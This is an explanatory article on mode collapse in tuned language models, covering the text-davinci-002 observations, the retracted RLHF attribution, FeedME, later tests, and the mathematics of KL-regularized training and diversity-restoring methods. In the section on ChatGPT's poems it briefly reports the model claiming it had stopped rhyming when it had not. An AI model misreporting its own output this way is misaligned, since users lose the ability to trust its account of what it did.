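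They also found that a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration on three tests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reported a matching result: its RLHF models scored about the same on gender bias as a base model sampled at a lower temperature. Both results seem to contradict janus, who could not restore variety by raising the temperature.

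The difference may lie in the tasks. In a multiple-choice test, only the listed options count. If a model assigns 99 percent probability to one of two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers that to 86 percent and raises the other to 14 percent. In open-ended text, the higher temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. The models differed too, and Anthropic's researchers warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

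OpenAI published its own comparison four months after janus's post, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report plots the model's confidence against its accuracy on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Before post-training, GPT-4's confidence generally matched its chance of being right. Post-training, in the report's words, "hurts calibration significantly". The plots show the model only before and after all of post-training, so they do not separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning.

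Calibration loss is related to mode collapse but distinct from it. Exam questions have one correct answer, so a model can be highly confident and well calibrated if it is nearly always right. Calibration loss and collapse overlap where the correct probabilities are known, as with a fair die. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites the GPT-4 result as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration, and attributes part of the harm to the chat format. Tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user.

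### One best answer as the goal

In a comment on janus's post, Christiano argued that much of the narrowing was intended. Text-davinci-002 was meant to do what the user asked as well as it could, not to sample from everything that might plausibly follow the prompt. He gave the example of a user who asks whether a claim is true when the model assigns it a probability of 80 percent. The model should answer "Probably" every time instead of "Yes" 80 percent of the time and "No" 20 percent, because "Probably" tells the user more than either.

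Christiano conceded that text-davinci-002 was probably not good enough to do this and would say "Yes" every time, hiding the 20 percent of doubt. A user could try to recover the doubt from the token probabilities, but he thought this would work only with the base model.

He also listed cases in which people want variety. Some users may want to pick the best of several drafts, or take a majority vote among several attempts at a problem. Others may want realistic continuations of web text, or may be studying the base model itself. He therefore thought OpenAI should offer both kinds of model.

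Random numbers were a harder case for Christiano's argument, and he blamed a limitation of the training method. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so its scores cannot reflect whether a model's numbers are evenly spread. He thought a model might need orders of magnitude more labels to learn to randomize properly. Another reader suggested showing evaluators three answers from each model when the task called for variety, such as generating story ideas.

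Christiano's argument is strong for factual questions, but text-davinci-002 did not consistently meet the standard he described. It switched between plain and evasive replies to the bug question, so it had not settled on one best answer. For a die roll, heavily favoring six is wrong. Fiction is less clear, because someone who asks for one story may be happy with an ending that everyone else gets too.

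Christiano's account of the goal is informed, but it was not an official statement. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he had left before the company released text-davinci-002. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he is returning as a director.

### What the outside reports added

The outside reports showed severe narrowing in a product that OpenAI had released. The summarizer, the wedding model and DeepMind's question writer were experiments, and anyone could attribute their collapse to excessive training or a weak penalty. That explanation was harder to apply to text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned for paying customers. The hedging in InstructGPT was the nearest precedent, but only repeated sampling and token probabilities showed how little the answers varied.

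Outsiders also found narrowing on prompts that seemed far from the model's training. The attorney story was probably unlike most of OpenAI's tuning data, whereas the summarizer repeated its template on the kind of Reddit post it had trained on, and DeepMind's question writer used the same prompt in training and testing. Ouyang and colleagues had already found that InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, both rare in its tuning data, and they considered this promising. The attorney story suggested that an unwanted habit could also carry over to prompts unlike the tuning data.

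Laboratory staff may have known more than their laboratories published, and janus did not work in isolation from them. In the post, janus thanks Ethan Perez and Tomek Korbak, who had both written about collapse under reinforcement learning, along with others at Anthropic and OpenAI.

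## Was reinforcement learning from human feedback the cause?

RLHF was not the direct cause of the mode collapse that janus described, because OpenAI had not used it to train text-davinci-002. It may have been an indirect cause, since OpenAI tuned that model partly on text from earlier models, some of which may have gone through RLHF. Three weeks after janus's post, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. The newer model did not have the older one's bias toward the number 97, but some users found its poems more alike than the older model's.

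### How the claim took hold

Conjecture published janus's post on 8 November 2022 under the title "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Looking back, janus could not remember exactly how this assumption about the training method had become a certainty.

Either of two OpenAI documents gave customers who read it good reason to think the default model on the company's API was an RLHF model. In *Aligning Language Models to Follow Instructions*, an announcement of 27 January 2022, OpenAI called RLHF the "core technique" for training its InstructGPT models and wrote that these models were now the default on its API. The InstructGPT paper also uses that name for the models produced by the full three-step method.

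The model's behavior also seemed to fit reinforcement learning. Janus took the model's unfounded confidence in one specific outcome as a sign of a training goal other than prediction. Reinforcement learning was a natural candidate because laboratories had already seen it reduce a model's output to a template. The model also returned to the same endings after its text was edited, which looked to janus like the result of training that rewards whole answers.

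For months janus had talked to dozens of people about the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF", and none of them corrected the mistake. Some seemed likely to know how the model was trained, and janus later wrote that their silence may have passed for confirmation. Their silence was weak evidence, because people who hear about a model's strange answers tend to discuss the answers, and few people outside OpenAI could have known how it had trained a particular product. An editor of LessWrong, a forum where the post also appeared, chose to promote it on the site and later wrote that knowing the real training method would probably have changed that decision.

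### The correction and the model index

On 19 November janus retracted the claim in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after several sources that janus considered credible provided evidence that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The correction also covered text-davinci-001. In the original post, janus removed "due to RLHF" from the title, left the body unchanged and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it described the model as trained with RLHF. The post's observations did not depend on the RLHF explanation. In the correction, janus also apologized for helping to spread the error, which was by then common on Twitter and elsewhere.

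That same day, janus found a hint in a side note to OpenAI's January announcement. The company wrote that it had trained the InstructGPT models available through its API with the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different" method. It said it would describe the method in a later publication.

OpenAI published the description on a web page called "Model index for researchers". *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces two of its entries. OpenAI said it trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which it defined as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It said it trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with PPO, using reward models trained on human comparisons. The index also listed text-davinci-001 and two smaller models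 under FeedME.

The index probably appeared between 28 and 30 November 2022, ten months after the announcement, although a LessWrong user writing in 2025 dated it to October. On 19 November, janus knew only of the side note. A reader later commented under the correction that OpenAI had "just released" a description of its models, and that description included text-davinci-003, which came out on 28 November. On 30 November, VentureBeat quoted the name "GPT-3.5 series", which was not public before the index, according to one later account.

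### The dispute over whether OpenAI misled readers

In February 2025, LessWrong users argued about those ten months. One user accused OpenAI of lying about its research and called this a definitive case. Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said that text-davinci-002 was the InstructGPT model from the paper. The second user agreed that anyone who didn't read the documentation very carefully could easily have believed it was, and that the company had done little to clear up the confusion, although individual researchers had. The first user asked for one example of anyone who had read the documents correctly before the index came out, and maintained that OpenAI had at the very least been "extremely misleading".

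The lesser charge is well supported. In the main text of the announcement, OpenAI presented RLHF as its method and the API models as the result, and it said otherwise only in a side note. Even there, it did not indicate that the "slightly different" method might involve no reinforcement learning. Janus, who had used the model intensively for months, did not realize this.

Lying is harder to establish because it requires an intent to deceive. The readers' mistakes are evidence about the wording, but they don't show what its writers intended. A company set on hiding the difference would also have had little reason to publish the note.

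### What FeedME does

In FeedME, the new model learns to imitate the top-rated samples and the human-written answers together. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without a reward model or a KL penalty.

Training a model on only the best-rated answers can by itself narrow its output. Suppose a stock answer makes up 30 percent of the samples for some prompt and gets a 7 half the time, while the other answers get a 7 one time in ten. If only the answers rated 7 are kept, every 100 samples yield 15 stock answers and 7 others. The stock answer is then 68 percent of the training examples, and a model that imitates them accurately will give it about that often.

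FeedME therefore has something in common with reinforcement learning. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each training update for an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to:

r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)

The second factor is the change to the model's parameters that most increases the log probability of that answer, and r is the reward. If r is 1 for an answer rated 7 and 0 for any other, the updates are the same as in supervised fine-tuning on the answers rated 7. This equivalence holds for a single round in which the model being tuned wrote the samples. FeedME's examples stay fixed, but in RLHF the model keeps writing new samples as it changes, so a habit that earns a high reward can grow with each round.

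How much the correction changed depends on the definition of "RLHF". Some people use the term loosely for any training on human ratings, which would include FeedME. OpenAI's index used the term in its strict sense, which does not cover FeedME.

### Habits copied from earlier models

Selection by labelers could explain the evasive answers about bugs, but they had no obvious reason to favor 97. The preference for 97 may already have been present in the samples.

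The source of the samples therefore matters, and accounts of it differ. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), an essay on the development of OpenAI's models, describes them as text-davinci-002's own completions. A reader of *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* asked the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike, and reported him as saying that they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few, if any, from base models.

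The reader realized that if an RLHF model had written the samples and already tended to give the same stock answers, RLHF would have caused that tendency and fine-tuning would only have copied it. But Leike had not said how OpenAI trained those earlier models. They could have been RLHF models, models tuned only on human-written answers, earlier FeedME models or something else.

Another reader thought the copying explanation likely, because in RLHF a model's own samples can reinforce its habits. This is a reason to expect stronger attractors from RLHF, but it doesn't show that any RLHF model wrote text-davinci-002's training examples. Copying also doesn't explain how the earlier model got its preference for 97.

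One simpler possibility is that the tuning data contained only a few requests for a random number, each with a single answer, and the model learned to favor those numbers. This explanation doesn't require any earlier model to have had the preference.

Records of which models produced the samples, and how OpenAI had trained each one, would settle part of the question. The rest would require an experiment. Researchers could tune separate copies of one base model on different data and give every copy the same prompts. They would first need to confirm that the RLHF model supplying the samples showed the behavior in question. The three main explanations predict different results.

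| Tuning data | Copying from an RLHF model | Selection by rating | Fine-tuning itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | No collapse | No collapse | Collapse |
| Top-rated samples from a model without RLHF | No collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| Randomly chosen samples from an RLHF model | Collapse | No collapse | Collapse |

More than one explanation could be true, so the researchers would also have to compare how severe the collapse was in each case. The second reader noted that outsiders could not do this with OpenAI's models because they didn't know what data the models had learned from. He or she proposed training new models on known data. Later studies, including *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity after each step of tuning.

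### The test on text-davinci-003

The release of text-davinci-003 allowed a rougher comparison. According to The Decoder, Leike described it as largely equivalent, but not identical, to the InstructGPT models. It had the same base model as text-davinci-002, so if RLHF caused the habits janus had found, text-davinci-003 should have had them too.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a March 2023 post based on work at Conjecture, reports a test of this prediction. Given janus's first random-number prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. Another user had already tried the model and found its random numbers much closer to davinci's than to text-davinci-002's.

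The Conjecture researchers then compared the entropy of the models' numbers on four prompts. Two came from janus's post, one a plain question and the other a conversation with an assistant. The two new prompts imitated a Python session and a command line, each about to print a random number. The models' entropies followed no consistent order across the prompts, and the base model's was not regularly higher than those of the tuned models.

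Two things weaken this result. The API reported probabilities for only some of the tokens, so the researchers could only calculate the highest value the entropy could have, by assuming the unreported probability was spread evenly. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. Janus had already found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly evenly distributed numbers when it imitated Python, so half of the prompts were in a format where little collapse should be expected. The researchers acknowledged that the new prompts looked unlike typical tuning data. They tried rewriting them as questions and answers, but their early attempts didn't produce a collapse either.

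The researchers also had to correct their baseline. They first compared the tuned models with davinci, until readers pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were both built on code-davinci-002. One of the researchers replied that using the right base model changed little, except that code-davinci-002 never had starkly lower entropy than the tuned models, whereas davinci had in at least one case. In the revised post, code-davinci-002 does have the lowest entropy of the three models on one prompt, a request for a number "uniformly at random". However, text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer that prompt with a number, so its entropy there means little.

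The die test had a similar problem. When the other user asked text-davinci-003 to roll a six-sided die, the model gave almost no probability to the digits 1 to 6 and much more to placeholders such as "X". One can force the model to choose among the digits, but the user doubted that the relative probabilities of such unlikely tokens meant anything. The prompt may therefore not work as a test of this model, even if it worked for an earlier one.

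The researchers also gave davinci the opening of the story about LaMDA's lawyer, up to the line where the lawyer says that machines are not people and have no rights. They sampled ten continuations at a temperature of 0.3. In six of them, somebody left within a few lines. Three fell into repetition, and one did neither.

This is good evidence that the ending did not originate in tuning, but it doesn't show that davinci's stories were as narrow as text-davinci-002's, because the low temperature made the likeliest tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.3, a token twice as likely as another becomes about ten times as likely. The researchers also ran the story on davinci rather than code-davinci-002, so this part of the test did not include the right base model.

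### Whether the KL penalty protected the newer model

The researchers pointed to the KL penalty to explain why text-davinci-003 kept more variety in its numbers. The penalty also limits how far a model's entropy can change, and supervised fine-tuning usually has no such limit. In a footnote, they sketched a proof that the KL divergence bounds the change in entropy, but warned that the bound might be too loose to matter in practice.

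The researchers described the penalty as tying the model to its base model, but in OpenAI's published method it applies to movement away from the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. If supervised fine-tuning had already created a preference for 97, the penalty would have helped preserve it. The researchers' explanation therefore works only if text-davinci-003 started from a fine-tuned model that still gave varied numbers, and OpenAI did not publish enough about its training to check this.

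In the comments, one of the researchers doubted that RLHF needed special measures against collapse, noting that Bai and colleagues had mentioned in passing that the penalty might be irrelevant. This is hard to reconcile with the post's own explanation. The writer Gwern Branwen suggested that another part of OpenAI's method had a similar effect. OpenAI mixed a small fraction of GPT-3's original training text into reinforcement learning to limit drops in performance on academic tests. Because this continues the base model's training alongside the tuning, it could also preserve some of the base model's variety.

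The researchers also used their result to argue against the copying explanation. They reasoned that if RLHF models generally don't collapse, training on samples from such models cannot have made text-davinci-002 collapse, so some other part of its training must be responsible. But text-davinci-003 came out eight months after text-davinci-002, so it could not have supplied those samples, and the models that did may have behaved differently. The result makes copying from RLHF models less likely to the extent that OpenAI's RLHF models resembled each other, but it doesn't rule it out.

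### Many wordings and one ending

Branwen accepted that janus's particular examples might be coincidences or fail to replicate, but he still thought that janus was right about the phenomenon and that the researchers had measured the wrong thing. A model can have many likely choices at each token and still end every text the same way. He compared this to a chess grandmaster who, against a mediocre opponent, may have several equally good moves at every turn, all of which lead to a win. The model that turned every story into a wedding party might have had ordinary token entropy until it reached the wedding.

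The entropy of a whole story can be split into two parts:

H(story) = H(ending) + H(story | ending)

The entropy of a model's stories is the sum of two parts, the first measuring how varied the endings are and the second how varied the stories are once the ending is known. Suppose one model has 16 equally likely endings and 64 equally likely stories leading to each. Its entropy is 4 + 6 = 10 bits. Another model has a single ending and 1,024 equally likely stories leading to it, so its entropy is 0 + 10 = 10 bits. If all the stories are the same length, the average entropy per token is also the same. A reader would notice that the second model's stories all end the same way, but total entropy doesn't distinguish the two models.

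Branwen suggested measuring entropy over longer sequences or comparing texts by meaning. The example shows that longer sequences would not be enough, because the two models have the same entropy even over whole stories. To tell the models apart, one has to group the stories by what happens in them. His second suggestion does this using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings should get similar numbers. If the samples all mean the same thing, their embeddings should be close together.

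One of the Conjecture researchers replied that they had tried this with OpenAI's embedding model and given up because it placed similar completions far apart. The researcher agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure and denied having meant that the earlier results were wrong.

Branwen's objection applies to generalizing from the random numbers to everything else that text-davinci-003 might write. It does not apply to the numbers themselves, because each was a single token, so the entropy of that token was the entropy of the whole answer.

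The objection became more plausible after *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) described "anchor spans", stretches of text that appear in many samples for the same prompt and seem to structure the rest. An average over all tokens can hide these spans if the text between them varies. The paper also suggests that this predictability is probably not just an accident of RLHF. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to make its own later text largely predictable, which conflicts with the base model's task of reproducing the full uncertainty of ordinary documents.

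### ChatGPT's poems

Poetry was Branwen's main evidence that RLHF models had collapsed. When ChatGPT came out, he and others were impressed that it could write long stretches of flawless rhyme, which earlier GPT-3 models had not done convincingly. He changed his mind after reading more of the poems, because nearly all of them had four-line stanzas with end rhymes, a very regular rhythm and a vaguely cheerful tone. ChatGPT kept rhyming even when told not to, and sometimes wrote that it had stopped when it had not.

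He tested the model on new rhymes and puns to see whether it understood rhyme. It gave six different explanations, all wrong, for a simple pun he had written. He concluded that it had memorized many pairs of rhyming words and used only those. As with the descriptions of letters, a stock form misled users about the model's abilities, but here it made the model look more capable than it was.

He also compared text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, with text-davinci-002, the FeedME model, on waka, a classical form of Japanese verse. After a few hours he didn't have one usable poem from the RLHF model. Its poems did not rhyme, but they all read like greeting cards. The FeedME model had no trouble changing topics or even switching to another form. This comparison is the most relevant to the effect of RLHF because the two models had the same base, but it rests on one person's judgment, without published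 samples or counts.

Sawicki and colleagues (2023), in *Bits of Grass*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models could write like Walt Whitman. Most of the models' poems used rhymed four-line stanzas, which Whitman's poems don't. Even when the prompt included 17 of his poems, only about 25 percent of the results departed from this style. In longer conversations, the researchers pointed out the stanzas and rhymes and asked the models to avoid them, but the models usually used them again.

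Varied examples had helped janus get text-davinci-002 away from its stock descriptions of letters, so the failure of 17 examples suggests that the models Sawicki and colleagues tested had a stronger tendency toward stock output. But they did not test text-davinci-002 or a base model, so their result shows how narrow the poems were, but not whether RLHF or an earlier step had narrowed them.

Branwen did offer an explanation involving human feedback. Most people can tell at once whether a poem rhymes but find free verse harder to judge, so labelers probably rated rhymed poems higher. This is plausible, but the ratings would then be more to blame than reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning on poems rated 7 out of 7 would also favor rhyme. Reinforcement learning alone may not make a model rhyme, since one user reported that an early version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had no comparable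 problem with poetry, even though Anthropic also used it.

### ChatGPT's jokes

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that over 90 percent were the same 25 jokes. They concluded that the jokes were not hard-coded, but that most were not original to the model either. ChatGPT could explain valid jokes accurately, but it invented explanations for invalid ones.

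The jokes show a different kind of narrowing from the poems. Two of ChatGPT's poems could share a form and a mood without sharing a line, so token entropy might not reveal the resemblance. Repeated jokes are easier to detect because once the first few words identify a familiar joke, the rest is almost fixed, and the token probabilities would be close to 1. Even if all 25 jokes were equally likely, choosing among them would account for only 4.6 bits of entropy in the whole answer.

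Like the Whitman study, the joke count is limited as evidence about RLHF because it includes no model tuned in another way. People also agree less about how much variety to expect. As with stories, someone who asks for only one joke may be satisfied with a famous one.

### Different collapses in the two models

One of the Conjecture researchers asked Branwen whether he thought text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both collapsed, but on different prompts. He answered that both were collapsed, and that text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, was worse. In his experience davinci was the most varied, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003, though he had not used code-davinci-002 enough to rank it. He found text-davinci-002's default output mediocre but easy to change with instructions or a few examples, while text-davinci-003's was hard to change.

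Other users had a different impression. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* claims that text-davinci-003 had recovered some of the ability to learn from examples that text-davinci-002 had lost, but warns that its comparisons rest on the community's collective experience and are not statistically strict. The claim is mainly about performance on set tasks, and Branwen was writing poetry, so both could be right. Branwen later withdrew his initial praise of GPT-4's poems as much easier to steer than ChatGPT's, unsure whether the model had changed or he had been too easily impressed.

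The KL penalty could explain why RLHF might narrow poems but leave numbers varied. If the model is equally likely to pick any of 101 integers at the start, always answering 97 gives a divergence of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 101. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 reward points, and labelers have no reason to reward 97 enough to offset that. If 30 percent of the model's poems rhyme at the start, always rhyming gives a divergence of only 1.2 and a penalty of 0.12 points. A mild preference for rhyme among labelers could raise the reward by that much. These figures are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish the starting probabilities or the rewards.

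Together, the model index and janus's observations established that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning in its final tuning. The Conjecture test showed that a model trained with RLHF need not share the preference for 97, and that the lawyer's departure was a poor example of behavior created by tuning. Branwen showed why such a test could not rule out that RLHF makes longer texts alike, and ChatGPT's poems and jokes were good evidence that at least one model trained with RLHF had become very narrow. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, on his website, Branwen now names both RLHF and instruction tuning as sources of the problem. Neither side had a comparison in which only the training method differed. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 had the same base model, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had tuned them on the same prompts, with the same labelers or for the same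 length of time.

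## Why would tuning make a model's answers more alike?

Tuning makes a model's answers more alike because it raises the probability of the answers that the training data or rewards favor, and the usual methods don't reward the model for keeping the others. Even a slight preference can be enough, because reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into near certainty. Proposed sources of the preference include narrow sets of example answers, raters who like familiar text, and training that teaches the model to write as a single speaker. Researchers have also tried several ways to restore variety, and the results are evidence about the causes.

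### Imitating one answer per prompt

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the average of −log q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the example answer y for the prompt x. If a prompt has only one example answer, this loss is lowest when the model gives that answer probability 1. The loss does not include other answers that people would have accepted, so they lose probability as the example gains it.

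A model also applies what it learns from one prompt to similar ones, which can preserve variety. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand differently worded requests for a random number, each with one answer. If the answers are evenly spread, a model does best on new requests by spreading its probability evenly too. If 700 of the answers are 97, it does best by giving 97 a probability of 70 percent.

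Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether supervised fine-tuning always makes a model's answers less varied. They measured variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For ten equally likely answers, it is 10 percent. The ratio of the model's collision probability to that of the people it should imitate is above 1 when the model's answers are too alike and below 1 when they are too varied.

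The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough survey data all four came close to 1. They also fine-tuned models on human solutions to programming problems, comparing the structure of the programs instead of looking for exact matches. On that task the models started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1 from both sides. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore restore variety as well as remove it.

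Their analysis also explains why small datasets often narrow a model. Suppose people choose between two answers equally often, but chance differences in small datasets leave half of the tuned models at 60/40 and the other half at 40/60. The models are right on average, but two answers from the same model now match 52 percent of the time instead of 50. This kind of random error always adds repetition. Systematic error, such as a tendency left over from the starting model, can increase or reduce repetition, so the net effect depends on the model and the data.

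These results apply to datasets that contain the variety people want. A survey collects many people's answers to the same question, whereas the example answers for an assistant may come from a few dozen contractors or, as in FeedME, partly from model samples that labelers have filtered. A model that imitates such a dataset perfectly will be as narrow as the dataset. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of training data methods, describes one response, Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on varied valid answers.

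### How a small reward becomes a large preference

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which shows how much variety a perfectly trained model would keep. For a single prompt, training tries to maximize:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

As before, π₀ and π are an answer's probabilities before reinforcement learning and now, r is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define a new distribution:

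π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Putting that into the first equation gives:

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π\*(y)]

The first term does not depend on the model. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible model is therefore π\*. Korbak and Perez derive this result and interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) contains a similar derivation.

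Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. Because the reward is in the exponent and β is usually small, modest differences in reward have large effects. As an illustration, suppose ten answers are equally likely, β is 0.05, and one answer has a slightly higher reward than the other nine.

| Reward advantage of the favorite | Probability of the favorite | Probability of each alternative | Entropy |
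|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 3.32 bits |
| 0.1 | 45% | 6.1% | 2.73 bits |
| 0.5 | 99.96% | 0.005% | Less than 0.01 bits |

FeedME's filtering has a similar effect, but it multiplies each answer's probability by the share of that answer's samples that labelers rated 7, not by exp(r/β).

### Why raising the temperature fails

The formula can also explain why raising the temperature of text-davinci-002 gave janus stock answers and then gibberish, but no sensible variety. Tuning adds r/β, plus a constant, to each answer's log probability. A higher temperature only divides all the log probabilities by the same number, which can't undo additions that differ from answer to answer.

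Suppose each of the ten answers is a single token and the vocabulary also contains 40,000 nonsensical tokens. Before tuning, each nonsensical token is e⁻¹³ (about two millionths) times as likely as a sensible answer. Assume the nonsensical tokens earn the same reward as the nine alternatives, and the favorite's advantage is 0.5.

| Temperature | Favorite | Nine alternatives together | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
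| 1 | 99.96% | 0.04% | Less than 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1.9 | 79% | 4% | 17% |

At a temperature of 1.9, nonsense is more than four times as likely as all the neglected answers combined. If every position in a 20-token answer had these probabilities, 98 percent of samples would contain at least one nonsensical token, often after a few words of the stock answer. janus saw a similar pattern, with little change at 1.4 and a breakdown at 1.9. Different assumptions would move the breakdown to a different temperature, so the example shows only that a simple reward effect could produce the pattern.

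### When a KL penalty allows collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. If the starting model gives every answer some probability, so does π\*, because exp(r/β) is never zero. The math is correct, but a nonzero probability is a very low standard for preventing collapse. In the example with an advantage of 0.5, each alternative keeps a probability of about one in 22,000, so few users would ever see one.

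GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They compare two answers, a and b, at the optimum:

log[π\*(a)/π\*(b)] = log[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

From this they identify two common conditions under which even perfect training gives a narrow result. One is a weak penalty combined with unequal rewards. If two answers start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used.

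The other condition is equal rewards combined with very unequal starting probabilities. Equal rewards are standard in training on math problems, where every correct answer earns 1. The last term of the equation is then zero, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers does not change, whatever the value of β. If the starting model strongly prefers one correct solution over another, the trained model will too.

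The title is broader than these results. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting model's imbalance, which would not count as collapse relative to that model. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which every high-reward answer should have a high probability. If the starting probabilities are fairly even and the rewards are close relative to β, the optimum of the same objective still has varied answers. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they limit the claim to "common settings" such as weak penalties and equal rewards.

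Their simplest experiment suggests that training can narrow a model further than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, the model ended up giving a single answer in all but one of the runs. That answer was usually 1, which the model had favored from the start. The formula predicts the original ratio in every run, so the differences between runs must come from the training process.

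Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this can happen. A model learns only from answers it samples, and it samples likely answers more often. In a simplified model of training, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers i and j changes at the rate:

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

A is the answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Suppose one correct answer starts at 40 percent, another at 20 percent, and wrong answers make up the rest. The two correct answers always earn equal rewards, so they have the same advantage, but the first gets twice the push because it is twice as likely. By the equation, when wrong answers have fallen to 1 percent, the correct ones are at about 88 and 11 percent, and the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to 8:1.

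Adding a KL penalty to this objective pulls the ratio back toward its starting value, and the optimum is still 2 to 1. Whether a real training run reaches that optimum depends on the strength of the penalty, the number of samples and when training stops. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they call collapse inevitable under the objective and write that the equation holds even with the penalty.

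Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes. That direction heavily penalizes a model for producing answers unlikely under the target distribution, but penalizes it less for leaving out some of the likely ones. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this kind of explanation, arguing that a sufficiently flexible model can match the target whichever direction is minimized, so the target itself is the problem. Both could be right, since the target might be narrow and the model might still fail to cover all of it.

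If the target is the problem, changing the reward should help. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Among the answers that pass a quality threshold, MARA picks the one that the starting model finds most likely, z, and replaces the reward of every other good answer y with:

r(z) + β[log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

Substituting this reward into the formula for π\* cancels the starting probability of y and makes every good answer equally likely. In many runs of the task with 1 and 2, the model learned to give both numbers almost equally often.

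The benefit was smaller on creative prompts. Qwen3-1.7B gave 3.96 distinct answers per prompt after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. It gave 4.14 and 4.62 with two versions of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. A separate reward model also scored MARA's answers higher. But on a measure based on the meaning of the answers, MARA did no better than ordinary training, and all the trained models scored below the starting model.

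### Rewards that score one answer at a time

The average reward, Σ π(y) r(y), scores each answer separately, so variety itself does not raise it. Branwen pointed out in a comment on janus's post that standard RLHF has no penalty for telling every user the same knock-knock joke, even if that joke is only slightly better than the others. According to Korbak and Perez, a perfect reward model would not solve this, because the problem is in the objective.

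Scoring answers separately also makes a model sensitive to small errors in the reward model. Labelers have no reason to prefer 97 to 96, but a neural network will seldom give the two exactly the same score. With 101 equally likely integers and a β of 0.05, an accidental score advantage of 0.12 would raise one number's probability to 10 percent, and an advantage of 0.27 would raise it to 70 percent. Janus found probabilities in roughly this range. This explanation is speculative for text-davinci-002, because that model could have acquired such an error only by copying an earlier RLHF model.

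The most direct test is to make the reward for an answer depend on the other answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this at Meta in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), with a method called DARLING. During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier groups those that mean the same thing. DARLING then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. Of two equally good answers, the one that repeats more of the others therefore gets a lower reward.

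They compared DARLING with ordinary GRPO and Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), an earlier method from Meta. All three started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The quality column gives the share of comparisons each model won on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o chooses between two answers.

| Model | Distinct answers | Quality (win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
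| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

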